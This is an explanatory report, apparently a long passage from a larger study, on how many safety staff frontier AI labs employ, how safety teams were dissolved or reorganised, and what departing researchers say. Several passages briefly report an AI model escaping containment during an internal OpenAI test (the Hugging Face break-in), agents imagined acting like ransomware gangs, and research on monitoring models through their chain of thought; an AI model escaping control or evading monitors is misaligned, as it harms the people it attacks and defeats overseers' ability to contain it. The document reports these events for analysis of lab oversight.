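Instead of counting staff, some researchers measure the share of a lab's publications that concern safety. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers. Finke used a Google language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve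 to each company's results over time. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke, given Anthropic's reputation as the safety-minded company.

Readers soon traced some of the fall to Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries many of its safety posts and which Finke's program had not searched. Another reader objected that the labs publish little of their work on making language models more capable, while Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of unrelated science, so the total that Finke divided by is not comparable across companies. Finke had already conceded that a blog post and an entry in an index of papers are not equivalent units, and that the three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did. The study is fairly good evidence of what the labs choose to publicise, but weak evidence of how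 many people they employ.

Insiders know things that none of these methods can reveal, such as which "member of technical staff" spends the week on safety evaluations. But faulty memory, loyalty and grievances can distort their accounts, and a former employee's knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported one former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had gone. An estimate like this can be right about the direction and rough size of a change, but it covers only the group the insider had in mind, so it tells outsiders little about safety staff in general.

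A company could answer most questions about the size of its safety staff from its payroll records. But when it publishes a number, it chooses the definition and the date, and it can look more diligent by counting every content moderator as safety staff. It can also decline to answer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of nine companies completed a survey for the 2026 report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. xAI was one of the four that didn't. If companies with small safety teams are less willing to fill in surveys, the average team size among respondents will be higher than the average across all companies.

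Securities filings deserve more trust, since investors can sue over false statements in them. US rules require a company going public to report its number of employees if that matters to understanding the business, but largely let the company decide which other staffing measures to report. A lab can therefore comply without reporting its safety staff separately. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing closely and listed ten main takeaways about the company's money, votes, computing power and attitude to risk. None gives a count of safety staff, although one is that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

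### How OpenAI can have 15 safety staff or 200

Differing definitions of safety staff could alone account for the whole gap between the two OpenAI figures. The next table starts with McAleese's 15 technical FTEs and 10 governance FTEs, then adds groups that a broader definition might include. The numbers for the added groups are invented, to show how quickly the total could grow.

| Group | People | Running total |
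|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 15 | 15 |
| Policy and governance staff | 10 | 25 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluators and red-teamers | 25 | 50 |
| Engineers who build classifiers and monitoring | 60 | 110 |
| Investigators who find and ban abusive users | 60 | 170 |
| Security staff who protect and contain models | 30 | 200 |

Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) put OpenAI's total staff at about 4,500 in March 2026. On that basis, the safety share is 0.3% using the count in the first row and 4.4% using the count in the last. A critic could cite the lower figure and a company spokesperson the higher one without either fabricating anything.

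Counts of safety staff vary even more when some employees do safety work only part of the time. If 40 product engineers each spend a quarter of the week on safeguards, a headcount can include all 40, a full-time-equivalent count includes 10, and a count restricted to full-time safety teams includes none.

Either figure may still be wrong. McAleese may have missed half of OpenAI's alignment researchers, and the figure of 200 has no traceable origin. The data still support the rough conclusion that the four labs' combined safety share was small, since it would be about 7% even if Olson found only half of the people who met the column's unstated definition. Mentat's figure, the contractor's notes and the missing entry in McAleese's table all suggest that xAI had very few safety staff. The data aren't good enough to rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

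### Growth and the falling share

McAleese estimated that the number of full-time-equivalent technical safety staff was growing by 21% a year and the number of technical safety organisations by 24%, while non-technical staff and organisations were growing by about 30%. One reader replied that the number of people working on AI capabilities seemed to be growing by 30–40% a year. If technical safety staff grow by 21% a year and capabilities staff by 35%, the ratio of safety to capabilities staff falls by about a tenth each year, to 58% of its initial value after five years.

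The 21% growth rate almost entirely reflects new organisations opening, and it doesn't show how fast existing labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their safety teams. McAleese's model gives each organisation its present size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, therefore has 30 technical safety FTEs in the data for both 2010 and 2025. This method also overstates staffing in the early years, as McAleese agreed when a reader questioned the figure of about 50 FTEs for 2015.

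It can still serve as a plausible rate in an example. A lab's new safety share equals its old share multiplied by the growth in safety staff and divided by the growth in total staff. Take a lab where 50 of 1,000 employees, or 5%, work on safety. Over a year the safety staff grows by 21% while the company doubles:

5% × 1.21 ÷ 2 = 3.0%

The lab has gained ten or eleven safety staff, and its safety share has dropped by two-fifths.

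OpenAI's plans come close to this case. According to Intelligibberish, the company intended to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, with the new hires going mainly into product development, engineering, research and sales. If it began with 200 safety staff and added 21%, it would end with 242, and their share of all employees would fall from 4.4% to 3.0%. To keep the share constant, it would need about 356 safety staff, or 156 hires instead of 42.

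Whether the fall in safety's share of staff matters depends on how much work the new growth creates for safety staff. A salesperson doesn't create much work for an alignment researcher, but a new model does, and so does a new product that lets a model act on its own. Suppose that 1,500 of OpenAI's 4,500 employees develop models, and that the expansion adds only 300 more of them. OpenAI would have about 13 safety staff for every 100 model developers both before and after the expansion, even though safety's share of the whole company would fall by a third. Comparing safety staff with model developers is a better way to show that safety is falling behind, because model development is the work that safety staff are supposed to check.

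The total number of staff is also uncertain. In March 2026, Intelligibberish put Anthropic's staff at about 1,500, six weeks after Olson published *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) put the total at roughly 5,000 by June. Either Anthropic more than doubled its staff in four months or at least one of these figures was badly wrong. A hypothetical group of 100 safety staff would make up 6.7%, 5% or 2% of the company, depending on the total used.

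Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 in less than a year. Its safety staff would have had to grow to about three and a half times its size to remain the same share of the company. Calculating the safety share of a company growing this fast requires safety and total headcounts from the same month, and the result may soon be out of date.

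### What a headcount leaves out

Calling a safety team small implies an estimate of how many people the work needs, and nobody has a good one. A commenter on McAleese's post gave as the two extremes the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 workers, and the law of gravitation, which took one person, Newton. The commenter thought some closer comparisons, such as the Human Genome Project with its roughly 3,000 researchers, showed that a few thousand focused people could make progress on a major technical problem. These figures came from ChatGPT. The examples show at least that the size of a problem doesn't determine the size of the team, because so much depends on who is in it and what resources they have.

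A headcount doesn't measure experience. If ten researchers who have studied a lab's models for years resign and ten graduates replace them, the headcount stays the same. The aircraft carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied coped with heavy turnover because their long-serving specialists remained to train everyone else. A lab that loses its specialists has a harder time coping with turnover, even if its headcount doesn't change.

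A count of safety staff does not measure their authority. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so doubling its size might make its recommendations more thorough but would not make them more binding. One reviewer who can stop a launch might prevent more harm than fifty who cannot, if that reviewer hears about the problem in time.

Computing power matters more in AI research than in most other fields, because many safety experiments involve training or running large models. A team of 50 researchers with 50 chips each has a quarter of the computing power of a team of ten with 1,000 each. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about $160 million for each of the roughly 5,000 people it employed in June, though the spending is for the future and the staff will grow. When a company spends so much more on computers than on people,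 how it divides its computing power is probably a better guide to its priorities than how it divides its staff. OpenAI used this measure in 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new alignment team.

Much useful safety work also happens outside safety teams. An engineer who notices that a scoring rule rewards cheating and fixes it before training starts has done safety work, whatever their title. If 300 engineers spent a tenth of their time this way, they would contribute 30 FTEs, twice McAleese's figure for OpenAI's technical safety staff. But a company can make this argument about almost any employee, and outsiders have no way to check it. This work also doesn't replace a separate safety team, because engineers who fix their own scoring rules are checking their own work.

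OpenAI already uses AI agents to test its containment, and such agents may soon make human headcounts a poor guide to how much safety research a lab does. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that OpenAI's AI labour force is equivalent to ten million workers this year, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic拥有的AI劳动力，将超过全人类*. If 1% of that labour went into safety, it would be equivalent to 100,000 workers, or 500 for each of the 200 human safety staff in the higher OpenAI count.

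It would be a mistake to count those 100,000 agents as staff alongside the 200 people. Agents also speed up capabilities work, so the important figure is the share of them that a lab assigns to safety. Copies of one model are likely to overlook the same faults, so a thousand of them may add little to what the first few find. Somebody also has to judge whether an agent's results are sound. If only experienced people can do that, human safety staff become more valuable as the number of agents grows, and a shortage of them slows down everything else.

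### Figures that would make labs comparable

A lab could resolve most of these disputes by publishing nine figures for the same date each year, with the previous year's figures recalculated under the same definitions. The table gives an example for an imaginary company. It measures staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs) and assigns each safety employee to one main role, so that nobody is counted twice in the first five rows.

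| Figure | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability staff | 40 | 50 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluators | 20 | 30 |
| Safeguards and abuse-prevention staff | 80 | 90 |
| Staff who secure and contain models | 30 | 35 |
| Safety policy, legal and compliance staff | 20 | 25 |
| Safety staff who do not report to the people they check | 15 | 15 |
| Staff who develop models | 1,000 | 1,300 |
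| All staff | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of computing power used for safety work, including agents | 6% | 9% |

A reader can use these figures to produce a narrow count like McAleese's or a broad one that includes all five roles. The broad count rises by 21%, from 190 to 230, while safety staff's share of the workforce falls from 6.3% to 4.6%. Relative to the number of model developers, the broad count falls much less, from 19 per 100 to just under 18. The share of computing power going to safety rises by half, and the number of independent checkers does not change. The workforce share and the computing share, each taken alone, would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about whether the company was neglecting safety.

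Removing any of the nine rows would likely reopen a dispute about how to count safety staff. Without separate counts for each role, readers couldn't tell whether a figure such as 15 or 200 reflects a narrow or a broad definition of safety work. Safety staff are compared with model developers because, in a comparison with all employees, a surge in sales hiring would make the safety share appear to fall. The computing figure accounts for work done by agents. The row on reporting lines is a crude measure of independence and doesn't show whether the 15 people have the authority to stop anything. Seniority is omitted because job grades differ too much between companies to compare.

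Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab would need an extra rule because the security and abuse-prevention departments at Alphabet and Meta also serve other products. Each lab could count only the FTEs that those departments devote to its models, and include the same FTEs in its total staff.

Companies might object that competitors would learn how they divide their computing power, but a percentage rounded to the nearest whole number would reveal less. Relabelling is a more serious problem, because a lab that knows outsiders will judge it by these figures has a reason to call more of its employees safety staff. An auditor could test for this by choosing fifty safety staff at random and asking each employee and their manager what the employee had worked on in the previous month.

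## Departures, dissolved teams and reorganisations since 2023

Headcounts don't show turnover, so departures and reorganisations need a separate record. OpenAI's record is by far the longest, but the company has also repeatedly created named safety teams with well-known leaders, and reporters notice when such a team closes. A lab that never named a safety team could reduce its safety work without a team closure for reporters to notice.

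### Superalignment and the promised computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment under its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then to run it on the vast amounts of computing power that the plan required.

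In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power (or "compute") it had already secured to aligning superintelligence. This was looser than it sounds, because OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to that work and the Superalignment team couldn't claim all of the compute. The amount was also based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of it.

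One person interviewed by Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* said that nobody told the team how OpenAI would spread the computing power over the four years. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. For example, if OpenAI had secured 1,000 units by July 2023, it would have promised the team 200. An even schedule would provide 50 units a year, while the back-loaded one would provide 10 to 20 a year for three years and at least 140 in the fourth.

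According to a Tech Brew summary, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1–2% of compute, on the oldest hardware. If that percentage uses the same base as the promise, it fits only the back-loaded schedule. OpenAI closed the team about two years before the final year of that schedule would have begun.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Leadership routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost its only member with enough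 influence to win arguments over computing power. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start. All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's resignation posts from May 2024. Leike described a long disagreement with leadership over the company's priorities and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also said the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Sutskever, who had announced a departure a couple of days earlier, expressed confidence that OpenAI would safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person.

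OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun folding the work into other research "weeks ago", so the decision to merge the team may have come before the two resignations. Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also said they wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones.

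Several people independently said that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of resources, and one of them spoke on the record. Their accounts are good evidence that a company can announce a safety commitment and then give it too few resources. The team's history offers little evidence about accidents, because the team studied systems that did not yet exist. Even a complete failure of its research need not have affected any model OpenAI released in 2024.

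### How unusual the 2024 losses were

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. He said about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained in August. Those who left included Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo said nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the "most capable and safest AI systems".

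Young technology companies often lose staff, which gives some context for the loss of 14 of 30 people. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures cover all kinds of employee, and outdated profiles will have distorted them somewhat, but they still give a rough idea of ordinary turnover.

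If OpenAI lost 33% of a group over two years at a steady rate, it would lose about 12.5% in eight months:

1 − 0.67^(8/24) = 0.125

In a group of 30, that is about four people, but Kokotajlo counted 14. The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo decided who belonged to the group, but an error of three or four people wouldn't explain the difference. OpenAI's AGI safety researchers were almost certainly leaving faster than its other staff in 2024.

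Why they left is harder to establish. Kokotajlo couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected that many shared the view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. Altman gave the New Yorker a vaguer explanation, saying "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. After Superalignment ended, some of the researchers who stayed moved to teams that let them continue similar projects.

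### OpenAI's later teams

| Team | Its job | Dates | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI smarter than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 people moved to other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and society were ready for AGI | Until October 2024 | Economists moved to the chief economist, others elsewhere |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | September 2024 to February 2026 | Seven people moved to other teams |
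| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | Late 2023 to July 2026, or still open | Subject specialists now report to the head of safety |

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) described the team's task as developing policies to help both the company and society. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Brundage left partly because of limits on what employees could publish. Quartz reported that Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit working on AI policy. A colleague who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, citing both the resignation and the team's closure, so the departures in the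 statistics below are not all independent.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team may not belong in a list of lost safety teams, because most of its members were probably not safety staff under this report's definition. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes it as a group of seven created to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Gizmodo called it the apparent successor to Superalignment, but Superalignment researched how to control models, which is very different from promoting a mission. OpenAI told Dataconomy that the change was routine for a fast-growing company and that the staff would do similar work elsewhere. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned five months later.

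The Preparedness team had more direct influence on releases, and its leadership kept changing. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's head, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. One former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person at OpenAI in a safety role who was "empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced Mądry, then stepped down in spring 2025 to become what Candela called an intern on a healthcare team. By then OpenAI had spread the preparedness work over several teams and put its governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews releases.

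In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. About five months later Scandinaro moved to studying AI that improves itself, and the Financial Times reported that the team was gone. OpenAI denied this, and The Next Web added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had also described specialists dividing the work by subject, so the two accounts differ only over whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

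Jain had held that post for only a few weeks. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving as OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI has put safety under a research leader.

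Two more exits followed within about a month. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports them alongside those of Altman's deputy, the former chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer. One of its sources considered the departures an overdue removal of weak leaders. Business Insider counted twelve executive departures during the year. Without comparable figures for other departments, it is unclear whether safety leaders were leaving unusually fast in 2026 or whether these exits amount to a second exodus like that of 2024.

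### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

The other labs have had less press attention, so a shorter list of known departures does not mean that fewer people left.

Anthropic has hired many of the people OpenAI lost. Leike joined within two weeks of resigning and began leading a team working on similar problems. Schulman followed in August 2024 but left after about six months and joined a start-up founded by Murati. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, left at the end of 2025 and joined Leike's team in January. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI a month later. When a specialist moves between two frontier labs, one lab loses a safety researcher, but the number of people working on safety across the industry stays the same.

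Anthropic's best-known departure was Mrinank Sharma, who had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company set it up in early 2025. Sharma resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. Sharma also described constant pressure inside the organisation to set aside what mattered most, but did not identify any unsafe model or overruled warning, so readers can't check this complaint as they can Leike's complaint about chips. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work, and that Sharma had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

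Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, though he said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly. In early 2024 Google split up a team that had reviewed its AI products against the company's ethical principles, after the team's leader left. Within weeks, Google DeepMind created an AI Safety and Alignment organisation and put Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, in charge. A record of departures alone would also miss the growth of the lab's AGI safety group, which reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. At those rates it had nearly doubled in about 20 months, though it was presumably still small and was recruiting when it published the figures.

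xAI had few safety staff to lose. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has advised the company since its launch in 2023, but an outside adviser is no substitute for staff. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support safety research, among other things. CNN reported in January 2026 that three more people had left in the preceding weeks: the head of product safety, the leader of a team on safety in later training, and the leader of work on the model's personality and behaviour. For a company with so small a safety staff, three such exits may have removed much of its experience.

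Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI products. It said the change would help it scale the work and that it would keep investing in safe development. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation. It also cut staff who reviewed products for privacy and other risks, saying automated systems could now do much of the routine checking. Most of these reviewers worked on privacy and regulation, so counting them as frontier safety staff would exaggerate the loss. Summer Yue joined Meta from the data company Scale AI to lead alignment at its new superintelligence lab.

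### Whether safety belongs inside research

Meta and Google defended their reorganisations with the argument OpenAI has used since 2024, that safety work should take place throughout a company and not in a silo. OpenAI used it again for the July 2026 merger, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. A spokesperson said that people need to understand what a model can do to make good safety decisions, and need to understand the effects on safety to make good research decisions. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

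Several safety experts outside the company made the same case to The Information in 2024, saying that isolating Superalignment might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it set the two groups against each other. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them. A reviewer who joins a project at the start can also change how the model is trained, instead of only objecting once it is finished.

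The critics object to who controls the reviewers. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* points out that Glaese reports to Chen, whose main job is to produce better models. If Glaese's staff find a serious fault shortly before a launch, their complaint goes to the executive whose schedule it would disrupt. Chen wrote in a memo, as reported by WIRED, that OpenAI was training models at a much faster pace and that release cycles had become much shorter. This is a good reason to involve safety staff earlier, but it is also the kind of pressure that leads managers to discount what safety staff tell them.

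Axios also reports the critics' argument that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a place in decisions. Superalignment fits this argument poorly, because it was a dedicated team with a famous leader and a public promise, yet it didn't control its own budget and the head of research could turn down its requests for chips. The example doesn't help OpenAI's case much either, because the same sort of executives who turned the team down run a merged organisation.

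Schuett's distinction between the people who build and the people who check resolves much of the dispute. Including the alignment researchers in OpenAI's merger is easy to defend, because teaching a model to behave well is part of building it. Including the evaluators, who judge the builders' work, is much harder to defend unless the Safety Advisory Group or the outside assessors can take a disagreement past Chen to the board.

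The Next Web suggested watching whether OpenAI itself would announce its next pause or someone else would discover it. OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which counts against the view that merged safety staff can never stop anything. It says little about who stopped the model. Four other kinds of record would be more informative:

- **When safety staff raise problems.** If the merger works, they should raise more of them before or during training and fewer in the last week before release.
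- **How often the builders win.** A log of disagreements between evaluators and researchers, with the outcome of each, would show whether the evaluators now lose more often or have stopped objecting.
- **Whether outsiders agree.** Outside assessors could rate the same models as OpenAI's own staff. If the internal ratings became steadily more lenient by comparison after July 2026, that would be strong evidence of lost independence.
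- **Who gets the chips.** Safety's share of computing power should hold steady or rise if the merger has brought safety closer to the centre of the company.

A simple comparison of accidents before and after the merger would not settle it, because OpenAI added much stronger monitoring in the same months.

### What a departure before an incident can prove

After an AI accident, someone usually points out that a safety leader had recently quit. This is weak evidence of a connection if safety leaders often quit anyway.

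Suppose that notable departures happen at random, independently of each other and of any incident, at an average of four a year. The expected number in any three months is 4 × 0.25 = 1. For random events of this kind, the chance of none is e^(−1), or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−1) = 63%

At eight a year the expected number is 2, and the chance rises to 1 − e^(−2) = 86%. It also depends heavily on how far back the critic looks:

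| Notable departures a year | At least one in the previous month | In the previous three months | In the previous six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 22% | 39% |
| 4 | 28% | 63% | 86% |
| 8 | 49% | 86% | 98% |

Four departures a year is close to OpenAI's actual rate. Eleven of the people named above left between January 2024 and August 2026, or 4.1 a year: Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Brundage, Lilian Weng (Heidecke's predecessor, who left in November 2024), Vallone, Achiam, Heidecke, Agarwal and Bakalar. The count depends on who is included. Business Insider counted eight departed leaders, and *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* counted Heidecke as the fifth or sixth in two years. Adding the Preparedness heads who changed jobs inside the company would raise the rate above five a year, and counting all five labs together would raise it further.

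The actual departures were clustered rather than spread randomly, with six of the eleven between April and November 2024 and four in July and August 2026. Only fifteen of the thirty months from April 2024 to September 2026 had one of these departures in the preceding three calendar months. An incident in a randomly chosen month would therefore have had a 50% chance of following a recent departure, somewhat below the formula's 63% but still high enough that such timing is weak evidence of a connection.

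One accident that follows a departure is weak evidence that departures cause accidents, even on the assumption most favourable to the critic, which is that every accident would follow a departure if the theory were true. If the theory were false, the chance of seeing a departure before an accident would still be 0.63, so the sequence is only 1 ÷ 0.63 = 1.6 times as likely if the theory is true. Someone who had given the theory a 20% chance should raise that to about 28%, or to only about 22% if there were eight departures a year.

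Several incidents would be more informative than one, if someone chose the list of incidents and the length of the window before looking at the departures. With four random departures a year, all five incidents in a set of five would follow a departure within the window by chance about 10% of the time (0.63⁵). With eight a year, this would happen almost half the time, so the same result would mean very little at a large lab with high turnover.

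OpenAI's most serious known incident, the Hugging Face break-in, doesn't fit the pattern. None of the eleven left in the three months before the company began responding to it on 5 July 2026. Achiam, Heidecke and Agarwal left or announced that they were leaving later that month, and Bakalar's exit became public in August. A six-month window would include the end of Mission Alignment, but at four departures a year, any six-month window has an 86% chance of containing at least one.

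xAI fits better. The three exits that CNN reported came shortly before users began using the company's Grok model to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people. One of the three had been head of product safety, which makes a connection plausible. But CNN also reported that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator. An owner who dislikes safeguards could both drive away the people who build them and weaken the safeguards directly. If that is what happened, the departures were a symptom, and persuading the three to stay might have changed nothing.

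To show that a departure contributed to an accident, an investigator would have to find which duty lapsed. The person who left may have run a test that nobody took over, or filed an objection that their successor never saw. Handover records and dated warnings could establish this in a single case without statistics.

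## What employees and former employees report

Handover records and dated warnings rarely leave the company, so outsiders mostly learn about them from employees. Employees also see which tests a team dropped and hear what managers said about deadlines. But those who speak publicly are an unusual group. Many resigned because they already distrusted the company, some now work for a competitor, and some still own shares in the company they describe. Colleagues who stayed know more about current practice but risk their jobs by speaking.

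This makes the number of public critics hard to interpret. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees. If 100 of them think its safety work is poor, and a fifth of those resign and explain why in public, the public hears from 20 critics. If 500 think the safety work is poor, but fear and unvested shares keep all but 4% of them quiet, the public still hears from 20. One statement that somebody else can check is therefore more useful than a long list of employees who say they are worried.

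### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and gave his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had led transparency work on the safety team. He also led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. He criticised a system he had helped to create, and blamed the company's culture more than any gap in its rules.

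OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow in scale as the models become more capable. A failure may be tolerable when it means an offensive answer from a chatbot, but an agent that can break into other companies' computers may do far more damage before anyone fixes the fault. Robinson cited the Hugging Face break-in and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), asked readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep and lock up hospitals.

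Improving safeguards may not offset this. If the number of failures halved every year while the damage from each one tripled, the total damage would still grow by half each year. Defenders of iterative deployment usually argue that small early failures teach a company how to avoid large ones, and that a lab that kept its models to itself would learn the same lessons later and with greater harm. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the failures are still small. The Hugging Face case does not clearly support either side. The model escaped during an internal test, so a rushed public launch did not cause the damage and gradual public release did nothing to limit it.

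Robinson wants labs to copy aviation and nuclear power. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes his hope that layers of safeguards and careful planning would keep an "occasional and inevitable human error" from leading to disaster. The comparison is limited because nuclear engineers can list many of the ways a reactor might fail before they build it, whereas labs often discover what a model can do after training it. Perrow would add that extra layers can make a system harder to understand, as at the Fermi reactor. Robinson partly allows for these limits by calling for a new science of controlling autonomous agents. Labs can plan more slowly without that science by giving evaluators more time with a model, even if they don't know what the evaluators will find.

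*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this concerns containment, while Robinson's main complaint was that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". A better answer to that complaint is OpenAI's decision in the same week to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed its safety tests.

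Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. 凤凰网 quotes one who wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out. Disclosure would help readers judge a leaver's incentives, since someone who still holds OpenAI shares stands to lose money by criticising the company, while someone who has sold them can speak without that risk. But a leaver's finances don't show whether OpenAI rushes its launches. The company could test that claim by publishing how many days its evaluators had with the final version of each of the 12 models whose reports Robinson oversaw.

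### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Two days before the essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied whether people can reliably monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. Both had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had co-led the company's work on safety cases. On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* contains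 a separate account from each of them, and all three deny acting outside the norms of their jobs.

Korbak says in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The three add that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies while the work went on. When Fortune asked about the dismissals, OpenAI did not connect them with METR or the break-in.

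Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep frontier models monitorable. He had shared materials with outsiders, but according to the letter, he removed sensitive details first, checked with his managers and discussed the work with board members and senior executives. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

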